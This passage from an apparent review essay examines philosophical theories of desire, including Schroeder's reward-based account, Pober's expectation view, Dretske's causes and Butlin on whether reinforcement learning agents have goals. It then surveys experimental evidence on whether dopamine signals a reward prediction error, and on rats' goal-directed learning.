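Timothy Schroeder agrees with Morillo that one system in the brain causes the familiar effects of desire, but he thinks the system's essential feature is its role in learning. In *Three Faces of Desire*, he defines a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal". A reward signal is one that can strengthen or weaken an organism's mental dispositions through reinforcement learning. On his account, action and pleasure are typical effects of desire but not part of what desire is.

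In their 2014 book *In Praise of Desire*, Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly give the example of Juan, a beginner dancing with an experienced partner. She moves towards him, he steps back in time with her, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile is a reward, so he wanted it. He probably wanted it as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as her approval.

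The theory is about intrinsic desires, which are desires for things wanted for their own sake. A person forms an instrumental desire, by contrast, by combining an intrinsic desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. The theory is also about standing desires, the kind a sleeping person still has.

Schroeder reaches this definition by treating desire as a natural kind, a category that science discovers, as chemists discovered what water is made of. We begin with whatever causes the actions and feelings we associate with wanting, and neuroscientists find out what it is, which may surprise us. Schroeder concedes in his survey that, on his theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still want sunny days, and that this is hard to accept.

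One advantage of the theory is that it allows a desire to stay equally strong while its effects vary. A parent does more for her child when she is wide awake than when she is sleepy, but it would be strange to conclude that she cares less when sleepy.

Hunger is an awkward case for Schroeder. Because the appeal of food comes and goes, he classifies the desire for food as instrumental. He thinks people want blood sugar and similar quantities to stay near their set points, and want this for its own sake. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this is all a hungry child wants for its own sake when reaching for a roll. The doubt seems justified, because an instrumental desire needs a belief linking it to what is wanted for its own sake, and the child has no beliefs about blood sugar. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) separates basic drives from desires because experiments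 suggest that the two influence action differently. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, takes the opposite view, that hunger is a pure desire to eat, not derived from any other desire.

### Three hard cases for the reward theory

An animal can want a reward that it no longer learns from. Once a light reliably predicts juice, for example, the juice no longer produces a prediction error, so a thirsty monkey learns nothing from it but plainly still wants it.

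Schroeder replies that a desire is a lasting feature of how the brain is organised. An animal wants juice if its brain is organised so that representing juice would contribute to the reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that stays wired to its switch while the light is off. The reply works for the monkey, because the juice still counts as a reward in the calculation, and the monkey would start to learn again if the experimenter withheld the juice.

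Schroeder's definition works less well for a creature that wants things but can't learn. Suppose the hungry woman woke up with her brain intact except that reward could no longer change any connection in it. She would remember where the shops were, feel hungry, compare the supermarket with the bakery and set off. By this definition she wants nothing, because nothing in her brain can strengthen or weaken her dispositions, and so nothing in it counts as a reward signal.

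His method suggests that a state can have all the usual effects of desire without being the kind of state that causes them in us, just as something can look like gold without being gold. He could add that the woman's reward system is a damaged example of the right kind, as a failing heart is still a heart. But that would not help with an animal that had never been able to learn from reward and searched for food using an inborn map, and it is very hard to believe that such an animal does not want food.

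The natural-kind method also assumes that desire is a single kind. Paul Griffiths, who developed the method for emotions, concluded that "emotion" covers at least two kinds, much as "jade" covers two minerals, and that scientists should stop using the term. If several brain systems turned out to produce the effects of desire, Schroeder's method would likewise require us to give up the concept. Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), a blogger who thinks people are driven by their desires, attacked the natural-kind claim soon after Schroeder's book appeared.

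A trivial learning program raises the reverse problem. A few lines of code can choose between two buttons, receive a 1 for the left button and a 0 for the right, and move the pressed button's stored value halfway towards the result. After three presses of the left button, its value has risen from 0 to 0.875. The program learns from reward, but few people would say that it wants anything.

Schroeder can answer that the program represents nothing as a reward, because the number arrives from outside and, for him, a system that represents the world must be able to get it wrong. That excludes this program, but a slightly larger one could have a sensor for red light and compute its own reward whenever the sensor was active. It could then misrepresent the world, because the sensor could misfire. Schroeder could demand richer representations or a more sophisticated kind of learning, but he leaves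 the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of learning that are still developing. He would be more consistent if he accepted that this larger program has a very simple desire, since he already allows desires in a creature that can't move or feel.

### Wanting what one expects to enjoy

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identified the wrong states. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of frogs' legs but tries them out of politeness and loves them. He also imagines Homer, who remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child and whose mouth waters as he unwraps one, but who then finds it sickly. Since the frogs' legs turned out to be rewarding and the chocolate did not, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frogs' legs all along and that Homer did not want the chocolate.

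Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge already wanted a certain taste and did not know that frogs' legs had it. Pober grants that this is coherent but prefers the ordinary description, in which Homer wanted the chocolate and Marge did not want frogs' legs until she tried them. In his revised theory, a desire for something is the reward system's expectation that it will be rewarding. In temporal difference learning terms, Arpaly and Schroeder tie desire to *r*, the reward received, while Pober ties it roughly to *V*, the learned estimate of future reward.

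His main argument is that a desire is supposed to make someone try to get a thing before she has it, but the system responds to the reward itself only after she gets it. The system's expectation can respond earlier, at the first sign that the reward is available.

Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because an expectation can be true or false and a desire can't. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but that a person should respond to that content differently in each case. If it rains, she should give up the belief, but the rain gives her no reason to give up the desire.

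The choice between the two versions affects how much we should blame addicts. According to Pober, Arpaly and Schroeder hold that drugs make the reward system expect too much, which adds a force to the addict's behaviour that does not come from her intrinsic desires. They conclude that she is less to blame than her actions suggest. If expectations are desires, the added force is more desire, so the argument fails.

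### Two causes of one lever press

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) offers a way to relate past reward to present wanting. It distinguishes a triggering cause, which makes a movement happen now, from a structuring cause, which arranged things so that this trigger produces this movement. When a doorbell rings, the triggering cause is the visitor pressing the button. The structuring cause is the work an electrician did years earlier to connect the button to a bell rather than a lamp.

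Suppose a rat has learned to press a left lever for food pellets and a right lever for sugar water, and each has paid off a hundred times. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more and then gives it access to both levers. A goal-directed rat should press the right one. We can test each explanation of the press by changing one fact and leaving the others alone:

| What we change | Lever the rat should press |
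|---|---|
| Nothing | Right |
| The rat has just had its fill of sugar water, not pellets | Left |
| In training, the left lever gave sugar water and the right gave pellets | Left |

The rat's desire for sugar water and the sight of the levers trigger the press. Past rewards from the levers explain why that desire leads it to press the right lever rather than press the left one or groom. So "it pressed because it wanted sugar water" and "it pressed because pressing had been rewarded" can both be true.

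Dretske also uses history to explain how the content of a mental state can affect what an animal does. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. One state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings tasty food, so the state comes to cause pecking, partly because it correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

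The same distinction removes part of the disagreement between Pober and Schroeder. The rewards the woman has received may have structured her brain so that the thought of dinner moves her to act, and the expectation of dinner may trigger tonight's walk. The rewards and the expectation would then both be causes of the walk, though the two philosophers could still disagree about which to call a "desire".

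Dretske's account fits a repeated movement better than a new plan. If the rat takes a new route through a maze, no reward can have strengthened that route. Reward may have strengthened the rat's habit of looking ahead, or made sugar water attractive, but an explanation of the route must also include the rat's knowledge of the maze and the reasoning that combined this knowledge with its desire for sugar water.

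The distinction also doesn't explain where rewards come from. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx restates the circularity in Juechems and Summerfield's theory as a regress: learning a new ultimate goal requires a target, which is what an ultimate goal is supposed to provide. We can't tell from the lever press whether innate drives stop the regress.

Dretske's distinction also does not settle the dispute between Byrnes and O'Reilly about what keeps the woman walking to the shop. Both can accept that past reward shaped her desire, but they disagree about the triggering and sustaining causes of her walking, and only experiments can resolve that disagreement.

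Dretske believed that an agent's behaviour must result from learning, and Dennett asked why evolution or design would not do as well. Butlin's partial answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. He accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent, because it would have no history. But a hungry replica would walk to the supermarket by the same mental steps as an ordinary person, so its lack of a history seems a poor reason to deny that it wants food.

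### Do reinforcement learning agents act for goals?

Computer scientists often call programs that learn from reward "agents". Butlin defends this usage but argues that Dretske's account would count too many machines as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, it produced a label for each image, received the correct one and adjusted its connections. Some internal pattern came to accompany pictures of pandas and to cause the answer "panda", for the same reason that the bird's visual state came to cause pecking. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

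Butlin argues that it lacks any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. He contrasts it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. Suppose that picking up a key earns no points but leads to a door worth 10, while picking up a coin earns 2 points and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, once the system has learned that opening the door is worth 10, its estimate for the key moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then picks up the key rather than the coin because the key leads to the door.

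For Butlin, something is an agent if it has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process that is sensitive to this instrumental value. The process has to use information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function has to be to improve results over a whole episode. Having a goal, in his sense, is the same thing as being an agent. He applies the test to several less obvious cases:

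| System | Is it an agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| DQN after its engineers switch off learning | Yes | Its choices still result from the right kind of learning |
| A network that learned to copy DQN from labelled examples | No | Its training compared answers one at a time |
| A planner whose programmer supplied the model of the world | No | It has not learned |
| A program that learns which of several levers pays best | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |

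By the same test, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent.

The verdict on the copy is the most questionable. The copy and the DQN with learning switched off could make the same move in every position of every game, so someone taking the intentional stance would attribute the same goals to both. Butlin replies that a goal sets a standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, and that this standard must have a source. In DQN, the source is a process that kept whatever raised the score. This explains the source well, but it makes having a goal a fact about the system's past, and that fact can't explain any difference in what the two systems do next.

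*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its present abilities, as something that can model what would happen if it acted differently. By that definition, the planner with a ready-made model should count as an agent, but DQN probably should not, because it stores values without predicting outcomes. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require a system's actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires, to make sense given its model of the world, and to have causes that an investigator can trace.

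Butlin says that his definition is not meant to distinguish goal-directed action from habit, and he does not claim that DQN has a goal in mind. DQN relies on stored values, so its behaviour is closer to habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin reserves a more demanding description, acting for reasons, for systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead. These systems also come closest to meeting the belief and desire criteria that psychologists apply to rats.

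### Which artificial desires could matter morally?

*Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* discusses the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. On this theory, we could harm a machine that has desires. The action-based theory would attribute desires to any system that does what it believes will bring about some outcome, even a planner with no feelings and no ability to learn. The intentional stance would attribute them to a chess program as far as its goals help us to predict it, which makes moral importance depend uncomfortably on how well we can predict the program without mentioning goals. Morillo's theory would exclude nearly every machine, because it requires pleasure and identifies pleasure with an event in brains, unless some artificial event could play the same part. Schroeder's theory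 would include many small programs that learn from rewards they represent, whether or not they feel anything. DQN would qualify under both Dretske's account, which emphasises learning, and Butlin's, which emphasises instrumental value, though Butlin is defining a minimal kind of agency, not welfare. Someone who thinks that only feelings matter could accept that DQN wants a high score and still see nothing wrong with switching it off in the middle of a game.

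## Whether dopamine carries a reward signal

Most of the theories described so far include a role for dopamine. In Byrnes's account it mainly trains the thought assessors, for O'Reilly and colleagues it marks progress towards a goal, and in active inference it signals confidence in a plan. Recordings of dopamine neurons can test some of these claims. The best-known hypothesis is that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, and most later experiments were designed to test it.

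### The recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares temporal difference learning with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice would have come.

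The equation for the error predicts these three results, as in the earlier example of the light and the juice. Each response occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. The responses also depended on timing. In a further experiment that Schultz and colleagues describe, juice that came half a second early or late made the neurons fire again, although the monkey fully expected juice.

The neurons responded in the same way to a small piece of apple and a drop of juice, but not to a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth. This is consistent with a signal consisting of one number. Schultz and colleagues noted that a learner that received only this number would know that things had gone better than expected but not in what respect, and might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. New stimuli also excited the neurons the first few times they appeared, although they had brought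 no reward.

To explain the timing of the dip, the model treats the light as a series of signals, one for each moment since it came on, each with its own learned weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how brains represent a stimulus over time. Several later challenges target the model's assumption that they do it this way.

### Restoring learning that a known predictor had blocked

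A correlation between dopamine firing and error does not show that the firing causes learning. The best way to test for a causal effect is to use a phenomenon called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns little about the sound even though food follows every time.

Prediction errors explain this. Suppose the food is worth 1, the light has a value of 1 and the sound has a value of 0. The learner adds the values of the cues present, so it predicts 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the sound gains no value. If an artificial burst of dopamine added 0.4 to the error, and the learning rate were 0.5, the sound's value would rise to 0.2 after one trial.

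Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tested this in rats. The rats first learned over about two weeks that a sound meant they could get sucrose by entering a port. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. The researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an optical fibre can activate them. One group had its dopamine neurons stimulated for one second whenever the rats got sucrose during the combined cues. A control group received the stimulation between trials. Another control group received light pulses through the fibre but lacked the gene that would have made its neurons respond.

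When the flashing light first appeared alone, the rats that had received stimulation with their sucrose spent more time at the port than either control group. This test took place a day after the last stimulation, so the effect lasted at least that long. But averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was only a trend that fell short of statistical significance.

The researchers also replaced the expected sucrose with water and, in a later test, gave nothing at all. Rats usually stop visiting the port in these conditions. Stimulation when they expected sucrose slowed the decline in visits, and part of the difference remained a day later without stimulation. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews experiments that found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error.

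Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation simply made the sucrose better by pairing stimulation with one of two equally liked flavours of sucrose, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. It is harder to rule out that the stimulation acted as a separate reward, which the rats learned to associate with the light. Steinberg and colleagues reply that the rats would then have had to compute one error for sucrose and another for stimulation, whereas blocking shows that cues compete over a shared error. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because competition between cues over one reward doesn't prove that a rat can't keep track of two rewards.

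The experiment shows that a burst of dopamine at the right time can cause learning. It can't show what natural bursts represent, because artificially triggering any signal that drives learning should have this effect.

### Ramps on the way to an expected reward

In 2013 Howe and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of rats running through mazes to a reward, and found that it rose steadily as the rats got closer. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that this was surprising because the rats fully expected the reward, so there should have been no prediction error on the way. A signal like this looks more like value or motivation than like an error.

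Gershman replied in 2014 that a prediction error can also produce a ramp if the animal's estimate of value curves upwards near the goal. Suppose a rat passes through four places on its way to food and the discount factor is 0.9. Values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 would give no error at any step, because each is 0.9 times the next. But if the rat's estimates were 1, 4, 9 and 16, the three errors on the way would be:

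- 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6
- 0.9 × 9 − 4 = 4.1
- 0.9 × 16 − 9 = 5.4

The error grows at every step, so dopamine should ramp up. However, this reply requires the rat's estimates to depend on something coarser than a separate value for each place, such as a single learned weight on how near the goal feels. If the rat kept separate values, it would correct them with practice and the ramp would disappear.

O'Reilly and colleagues would also expect something like a ramp if progress towards a chosen goal is rewarding in itself, though they too would have to explain why progress the rat expected still causes a response. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, connect the ramps in mice to the timescale of the task, which is not central to either explanation. The ramps therefore rule out little beyond the simplest version of the error hypothesis.

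### Learning when nothing changes in value

In other experiments, animals first learn an association without any reward. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly plays a rat a tone followed by a click, with no food, and later pairs the click with food. When the rat next hears the tone, it looks for food, although food has never followed the tone. It must have learned that the tone leads to the click before either sound predicted food.

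When a neutral click follows a neutral tone, no error about value should occur at the click, so on the standard account dopamine should play no part in learning the link between them. In rats, however, suppressing dopamine neurons at the transition between two neutral cues prevented this learning, and stimulating them restored it when another cue had blocked it. Dudhabhate and Costa count such results among the strongest challenges to this account. A defender can still suggest that stimulation gave the tone some value and suppression took value away, but then the rats' behaviour would resemble knowledge of the sequence only by coincidence.

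Rats normally start learning about a blocked cue if the reward changes. Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward features*, either added extra reward or switched to a different flavour that was worth no more than the old one. Blocking the brief rises in dopamine prevented the learning in both cases.

The flavour result is easier to reconcile with reward prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa describe proposals that different dopamine neurons contribute to several value estimates in parallel. If a rat expects banana and gets chocolate, the error for banana is −1 and the error for chocolate is +1. These errors cancel when added together, but two groups of neurons could signal them separately. This doesn't help explain the result with the tone and the click, where there is no reward.

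One alternative is that dopamine signals prediction errors about events in general, not just about value. Costa's own experiments are among the evidence for this, so the review is not an independent assessment. If this is right, dopamine helps an animal learn a map of its world as well as the value of the places on it. A hungry woman planning a trip needs both, and Byrnes's theory, in which dopamine mainly trains evaluations, would have to be extended to include this additional role.

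### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction error more completely. They propose that an animal learns mostly backwards, by searching its memory for what came before an important event, whereas in temporal difference learning it predicts forwards from a cue to whatever will follow. In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals that the cause of the present event is worth learning.

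The two directions can give different answers. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones in an hour, and sucrose follows each of them. It also gets ten drops of sucrose without warning. The tone is a perfect predictor, because sucrose follows it every time, but only half of all the sucrose came after a tone. The model stores the backward figure and converts it by Bayes' rule:

p(reward given tone) = p(tone given reward) × p(reward) / p(tone) = 0.5 × 20/10 = 1

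In most laboratory tasks the forward and backward figures rise and fall together. In simulations, the model of Jeong and colleagues reproduces blocking, unblocking and the classic effects of reward size and probability, so the evidence from monkeys and the first optogenetic experiment can't distinguish between the two models. Jeong and colleagues therefore devised eleven tests for which the models should give different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice with a fluorescent sensor. The table gives six of the comparisons.

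| Situation | If dopamine is a reward prediction error | If learning is retrospective | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice that have never had sucrose get drops at random times | Response to sucrose falls slightly | Response rises | Rose in every mouse |
| The gap before a random drop is longer than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger response |
| Sucrose comes 9 seconds after the tone and no longer 3 | Response to the tone shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
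| Sucrose stops following the tone | Response to the tone fades along with licking | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| Extra sucrose arrives between tones | No change, if only the time from tone to sucrose counts | Rapid fall | Fell faster than when sucrose stopped |
| A second cue sounds while the mouse awaits sucrose from the first | A dip | A smaller rise | A smaller rise |

The first row is the hardest for the standard account to explain, because no drop of sucrose is less expected than the first. The mice licked eagerly from the start, so they probably did not have to learn to like sucrose. A defender of the account would need to find something else that changed over the early drops, such as how quickly the mice noticed each drop.

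The result with extra sucrose is much less damaging, because a temporal difference learner can also give value to the time between tones. If that waiting period is worth 0 and the tone is worth 1, the error at the tone is 1. If free sucrose raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error at the tone falls to 0.6. The prediction therefore depends on which stretches of time the theorist assumes the animal treats as separate states.

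Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) based their defence on this in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They too gave mice extra rewards, but for some mice a different cue announced the extras. Unannounced extras reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, whereas announced extras left both unchanged. The backward figure is the same in both cases, because the original cue comes before a smaller share of the rewards in each. A temporal difference error explains the different results if the animal computes the error from beliefs about which part of the task it is in, since an announced reward adds value to its own cue and not to the waiting time.

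Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) also connect dopamine to an animal's inferences about its task, in this case when it learns by acting (*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*). Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) also found that dopamine depends on more than how often a cue and a reward occur together (*Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*). Researchers on both sides now accept this but disagree about the calculation behind it.

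Under the retrospective model, an animal updates its memory of a cue only when rewards occur. It should therefore keep the memory if rewards stop, but lose it if rewards continue after a different cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports that animals were slower to relearn an old cue if rewards had followed a different one in the meantime, and that inhibiting dopamine at the time of those rewards removed the effect. The usual explanation for why old learning survives is that an animal assigns the unrewarded period to a new context, but models of this kind did not reproduce the slower relearning in simulations.

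### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the trials

The same laboratory has found that how fast mice learn depends on the time between rewards. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a quarter-second tone meant sucrose was coming. The groups differed in how long they waited between trials. Multiplying this wait by the number of trials gives the approximate total training time.

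| Time between trials | Trials before mice learned | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards were between 30 seconds and 10 minutes apart, the amount learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. The one-minute group therefore needed ten times as many trials as the ten-minute group to learn the same amount. The dopamine response to the tone fit the same rule, emerging after 36 trials in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. The rule failed when rewards were one hour apart, where it predicted learning within 1.3 trials.

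Retrospective learning gives a reason for the rule. Converting by Bayes' rule makes sense only if the backward figure and the overall rates of cues and rewards cover the same period. But the animal updates the backward figure only at rewards, so for six rewards an hour to cover the same period as sixty, each has to count ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for why mice learned in fewer trials when the trials were ten minutes apart rather than one. Mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, still learned slowly, so the ten-minute group did not learn faster just because it was less full or less tired. Leaving mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials made no significant difference. Extra tones without sucrose did not slow the ten-minute group. Free chocolate milk between trials slowed it slightly, so that it took 12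 trials to learn, but it would have taken about 27 if every kind of reward counted equally.

These controls are good, and the rule is a real problem for existing temporal difference models, in which the theorist chooses the learning rate. The rule is weaker evidence about what dopamine signals. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the retrospective model scored 347 and the standard model 446. A temporal difference model whose learning rate Burke and colleagues scaled by hand scored 353, although it still needed more total training time when the trials were further apart. Much of the standard model's poor fit therefore comes from its learning rate, which could be set by a different rule while keeping the prediction error. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the retrospective model, is also an author of most of the studies that support it, so replications by other labs would be valuable.

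### Dopamine for movements

Some dopamine neurons seem to have little to do with reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a port on one side after hearing mostly high notes and to one on the other side after mostly low notes. The team recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens region and in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens region behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and barely responded to the outcome.

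They argue that the signal in the tail is an action prediction error, which is the difference between what an animal does and how far it was expected to do it:

action prediction error = action taken (1) − expectation of that action

If a mouse does not expect at all to go left when it hears a low note, going left gives an error of 1. Once it goes left nine times out of ten, the error is 0.1. The recordings fitted this pattern. The signal shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning. It was smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal.

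Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice biased them towards repeating that choice, while stimulation at the time of the outcome did not. So a mouse can become more likely to do something because it did it before, regardless of reward. This is close to the ordinary idea of a habit. But the signal strengthens whatever the animal does, good or bad, and modelling by Greenstreet and colleagues found that it can't support learning from reward by itself. A reward prediction error is also needed, to get the animal to start choosing the right action.

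The result therefore limits the original hypothesis but does not refute it. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and activity, and that the 1997 figure of 55 to 80% already left many neurons unexplained. They think reward prediction errors are clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens.

Bakhurin and colleagues (2025) measured the small forces that mice exert while learning about reward, and found dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area that fire before the animal pushes forwards or backwards. Mice push differently when a reward is large, unexpected or missing, so they argue that force can explain dopamine responses that others interpret as prediction errors. Most experimenters have not measured movement this finely, which is a serious gap in the older evidence. But if dopamine only adjusted how hard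 an animal pushes at the time, it would be difficult to explain why stimulation during training changed what Steinberg's rats did a day later. The neurons may well both adjust force and signal prediction errors.

### A circuit that subtracts

If the brain computes a temporal difference error, some circuit has to do the subtraction, and Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard may have found that circuit. The work appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and had not been published in a journal by June 2026, when Mesa (2026) reported on it in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

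Natural rewards activate much of the brain, so the researchers replaced water with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens of mice. They paired an odour with this stimulation, and over time the D1 medium spiny neurons there became more active in response to the odour. These neurons send signals back to the dopamine neurons. Stimulating the D1 neurons made the dopamine neurons fire a burst and then, slightly later, slow down.

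A burst followed by inhibition amounts to subtracting the recent past from the present. Suppose the striatal neurons signal value, and their input counts for +0.9 at once and −1 a moment later:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value signalled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Response of dopamine neurons | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

The response rises sharply when value appears and falls sharply when it disappears. The ratio of excitation to inhibition acts as the discount factor, so an animal with weaker excitation would care less about rewards further in the future. The circuit gave the same kind of response in mice that had no training, so it seems to be built in.

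This strongly supports the idea that the brain can approximate a temporal difference error with a simple mechanism, but it doesn't show that the circuit produces the error in everyday behaviour. Costa told Mesa that the researchers had looked at facial expressions after training but had not shown that the stimulation changes choices, and that other brain regions in the awake mice could still have contributed. Namboodiri said that the work does not completely rule out his model, which also involves comparing the present state with an earlier one. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on dopamine.

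| Finding | Account it favours | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts move from juice to light, with a dip when juice fails to come | Reward prediction error | Other models reproduce the pattern |
| Stimulation restores blocked learning | Dopamine teaches | Artificial bursts don't reveal what natural ones represent |
| Ramps before expected reward | Value or motivation | Curved value estimates can produce ramps |
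| Dopamine needed to link neutral cues | Prediction errors about more than value | Stimulation or suppression may itself change a cue's value |
| Response to random sucrose grows with experience | Retrospective learning | Mice may get quicker at noticing the drops |
| Announced extra rewards leave a cue's response unchanged | Error based on beliefs about the task | The animal's beliefs have to be inferred |
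| Learning per reward grows with the time between rewards | Retrospective learning | The rule fails at one hour and may concern only the learning rate |
| Movement signals in the tail of the striatum | Action prediction error | Reward errors persist elsewhere |
| Firing before pushes forwards and backwards | Control of force | Does not easily explain lasting learning |
| Burst followed by inhibition in untrained mice | Temporal difference error | No test yet of its effect on choices |

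On this evidence, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens probably carries something close to a reward prediction error, computed from a more detailed representation of the task than the 1997 model assumed. It is very unlikely that all dopamine carries this signal.

### Where the reward in the error comes from

Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need to compute the prediction error. The list included a measure of how the prediction is changing, which Uchida's circuit may supply, and access to a measure of reward, *r*. Uchida's experiment can't explain how the brain gets the measure of reward, because a laser took the place of the reward. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who praised the study, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines what a reward is worth.

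Suppose a runner thinks she has a 40% chance of finishing a marathon in under four hours, and she finishes in 3:58. If success counts as 1, the prediction error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and her dopamine neurons should fire a burst. In Byrnes's theory, the 1 comes from innate circuits that respond to pride or the prospect of approval. Juechems and Summerfield would say it comes from comparing her time with the goal she set. The burst is the same size in either case, so even a precise recording of it supports both theories equally.

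Replacing the prediction error with retrospective learning would still leave open where the reward *r* comes from. In that model, some events, such as receiving sucrose, are assumed to be innately meaningful, and others become meaningful by causing them. An action prediction error doesn't include reward, so the question doesn't arise, but it also can't explain why the mouse learned to go to the correct side. To find out where *r* comes from, experimenters have to keep the outcome the same and change what the animal needs or wants.

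## What happens to goals when bodily needs change

A food pellet is worth much more to a hungry rat than to a full one. If built-in drives set the worth of an outcome directly, a rat's behaviour should change as soon as its needs do. If the rat has to learn what the outcome is worth in each bodily state, it should carry on as before until it has eaten or drunk in the new state. Experimenters have found both results, and which one they get seems to depend on whether the rat is responding to a cue or choosing an action.

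### A maze learned without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never found any, and a third first found food on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the third group did as well on day 12 as the first. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but did not use this knowledge until there was food to reach. Psychologists call this latent learning.

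Stored values that spread back one step at a time can't easily explain such a sudden improvement, because a single meal should have made only the last stretch of the maze attractive. The rats without food improved a little, perhaps because they liked getting out of the maze, so their exploration may have brought some reward.

The experiment shows that rats can learn where things are without food. It can't show how they know what food is worth, because the third group ate the food while hungry on day 11, before its performance improved on day 12.

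In an experiment published in 1952, Thistlethwaite separated the two kinds of knowledge. Thirsty rats learned to find water in a maze that also contained food. When they were later hungry, they kept going to the water and ignored the food (Dayan and Berridge, 2014, *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*). They began to seek the food only after eating it while hungry. Tolman thought long training had narrowed the rats' mental map of the maze.

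### Devaluing an outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether a rat presses a lever because it wants what the lever delivers. In their 1981 experiment, rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind free. Adams and Dickinson then made the rats ill away from the lever, some after eating the pellets they had worked for and others after eating the free ones. The rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came.

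The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than the others. They had never received a pellet they disliked after pressing, so a stored value for pressing would still have been high. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever delivered pellets with their new dislike of them. The test had to be run without pellets, because otherwise the rats could have learned to press less by tasting the pellets they earned.

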